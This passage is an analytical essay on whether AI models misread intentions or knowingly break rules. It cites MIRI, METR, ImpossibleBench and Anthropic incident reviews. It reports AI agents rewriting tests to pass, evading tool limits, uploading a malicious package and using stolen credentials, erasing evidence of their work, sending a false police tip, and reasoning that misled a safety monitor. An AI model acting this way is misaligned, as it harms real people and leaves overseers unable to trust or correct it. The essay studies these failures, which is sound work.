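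MIRI's researchers often told stories about wishes that go wrong. In one by Yudkowsky, someone wants to rescue their mother from a building and wishes for her to be farther from its centre, but doesn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used an example from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

Barnett distinguishes between an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about human values. An AI that understands human values might not provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand values and thought it would be hard to make it care about them. But Barnett argues that MIRI also expected the function to be hard to get, and that GPT-4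 came close to providing one. People could ask it whether an outcome was good, and its answers were nearly as sound as an average person's. Barnett concludes that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment somewhat easier than they used to.

Their answer, as Barnett summarises it, is that the argument was always about making an AI care. He quotes Soares, who remembers people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language skills so early, and says this changed some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky later added a disclaimer to the story about the mother. A reader who reviewed Barnett's post takes the disclaimer to mean that the story was only about how complex human values are.

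A passage that Barnett quotes from MIRI's technical agenda supports both sides. In it, MIRI warns that a system smart enough to figure out its intended goals must also be built to pursue them, which is MIRI's answer. But MIRI also describes people's intentions as vague and dependent on context, and considers it implausible that anyone could write them out in full, even for simple tasks. So Barnett seems to be right that MIRI once expected both parts to be difficult.

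It is less clear whether the function is now available, because the ethical questions GPT-4 answered were mostly about values that many people share, not the wishes of a particular person or firm.

A judge as good as an average person may also be too unreliable for a powerful system to optimise against. If the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, a system that generates a million harmful plans will find about 1,000 that pass. Barnett anticipates the demand for a higher standard and calls it unreasonable, partly because Yudkowsky's story was about judgements that ordinary people would make. That is a fair point about what MIRI wrote, but it doesn't address whether such a judge would be reliable enough.

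In a comment a year later, Barnett restated the main idea more simply, saying that language models usually do what their users mean instead of following instructions so literally that they cause harm, as happens in the old stories.

### Breaking rules that a model can state

Models that usually do what users mean may still do something else when it would earn a higher score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had achieved impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted but seemed misaligned with users' goals.

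*ImpossibleBench* (2025) made such cheating easy to identify by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass the tests. For the earlier delivery function, the instruction could be that delivery is free on an order of exactly $50, while a test expects a $5 fee. An honest agent would report the conflict. An agent that passes must have rewritten the test, added a special case or otherwise gone against the instruction. Frontier models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more.

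If models cheated only because they misunderstood their instructions, stronger models should have cheated less. But a model might honestly take a failing test as a correction to the instruction, so this kind of experiment is convincing only if the prompt makes clear whether the test or the instruction takes priority.

The problem persisted in 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the organisation's first Frontier Risk Report, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two of the cases. An Anthropic agent exploited loopholes in its assignment after its programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. An OpenAI model was told to use certain software but did not, then added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer. In both cases, the rule was in the instructions, so missing information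 does not explain the behaviour. The attempt to erase evidence also suggests that the OpenAI model had registered that somebody might object.

### Knowing, not knowing and not wanting to know

Anthropic has investigated some cases in enough detail to test what its models would have done with better information. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The instructions also didn't say which systems they were allowed to attack.

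Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. So the model had apparently misread a limit, like the assistant that bought apples. But Christiano also expects an aligned assistant to try to clarify what people want when a lot depends on it, and Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption.

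Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. According to The Decoder, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026.

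When Anthropic's researchers replayed this run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned the possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

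This last result is hard to classify as either a model not knowing what people want or a model knowing but not acting on it. Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from the evidence, but tended not to when that conclusion would have ended its task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It originally described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying they were in a simulation, but it now thinks it relied too much on what the models said they believed.

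Newer models have improved but still don't do well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

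### Misread limits and evaded limits

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were less serious, and Anthropic says they had minimal impact. They are closer to everyday work because they include internal use of Claude as well as evaluations. Anthropic sorts them into four categories and gives few details, partly because the affected organisations asked not to be named. The right-hand column below is therefore only a judgement of what probably happened.

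| What Claude did | Misread limit or evaded limit? |
|---|---|
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages | Evaded |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | Evaded |
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Probably evaded, unless it thought the server was there to be attacked |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Probably misread |

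Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used a form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip. Read literally, the instructions allowed this. They didn't say that a made-up task mustn't send false information to people who will act on it, an exception hardly anyone would think to state. The model could have inferred that exception without special knowledge of the police or Anthropic, so this looks like a failure to consider the consequences.

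A model that uses a link shortener to get past a restriction must have detected the restriction, but it may not have inferred that the restriction was intentional. Tools often have limits that protect nothing, and programmers work around those every day. So the model still has to infer why a limit exists, much as a code reviewer has to infer whether a missing check is deliberate. A fee is easier to interpret because its purpose is obvious.

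Anthropic could settle many of these cases by repeating the replay experiment with an added sentence such as "This limit is deliberate, so stop if you reach it." A model that had misunderstood the limit should then stop, while one trying to finish regardless would probably look for another way around it.

### How far a code reviewer resembles an assistant

A reviewer of unfamiliar code has to infer the intentions of strangers who aren't there to ask. An assistant usually works for someone who is present, can answer questions and wants the assistant to understand. People also write instructions for a reader, whereas they write executable code for a machine. For these reasons, models probably misunderstand users in conversation less often than their poor results on hidden business rules suggest.

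The comparison becomes closer as agents work alone for longer. Anthropic's security exercises involved 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns. An agent on the web also meets limits set by people other than its user, such as the owner of a site that charges for data. The user probably wants the agent to respect those limits but may not know they exist. The agent then has to infer the intentions of strangers who aren't there to ask, as a code reviewer does.

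Misjudging intent is riskier for an agent than for a code reviewer. A reviewer who wrongly reports a flaw wastes a developer's time, but an agent that wrongly decides it has permission may do something it can't undo. An agent in the middle of a task also has more to gain from a convenient reading of the rules, because a strict reading may keep it from finishing. Tests of code review would not detect this problem in a model like Mythos 5, which reads evidence well unless the correct conclusion would block its task.

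### What follows under each of the four views

If the main problem is missing information, more capable models would help little, and developers should put more effort into recording what people want and letting agents ask about it. An obvious first step would be to state which systems an agent may attack. The replays suggest this would have helped with Opus 4.7, but perhaps not with Mythos 5.

If models are weak at inferring unstated rules, many of their unwanted actions are honest mistakes, and better inference should make such mistakes rarer. The danger would be greatest while models are skilled enough to break into a server but still poor at inferring that they shouldn't. On this view, developers should limit what an agent can do according to how well it infers such rules, not just how well it performs its tasks. However, better inference alone wouldn't stop a model from breaking rules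 it can already identify, and *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating among stronger models.

If models can infer intent but search badly, an agent may miss a limit because it never looks for one. ABSENTIA found far more flaws when it gave every route its own agent. A similar procedure could make an agent pause before each action that affects the outside world, list who might object, and look for evidence of what they want. Haiku 4.5 might have withheld the false tip if something had made it consider who would read the form. But an agent with a stake in the answer might do this review as badly as Mythos 5 assessed its surroundings, so a separate copy without the preceding context would probably do it better.

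If the difficulty lies in checking, it also affects training. When passing a test differs from doing what somebody meant, training rewards the model for passing the test, even if the model can distinguish the two. Weak checking could therefore produce models that can identify what people want but do something else.

Using a second model as the judge solves only part of this problem. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because its reasoning misled the monitor into accepting that the systems were simulated and no real harm was occurring. A crash detector can't be misled this way. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that blocked harmful actions as they happened did catch the behaviour reliably, so a judge may do better if it looks at what a model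 does and gives less weight to the model's explanation.
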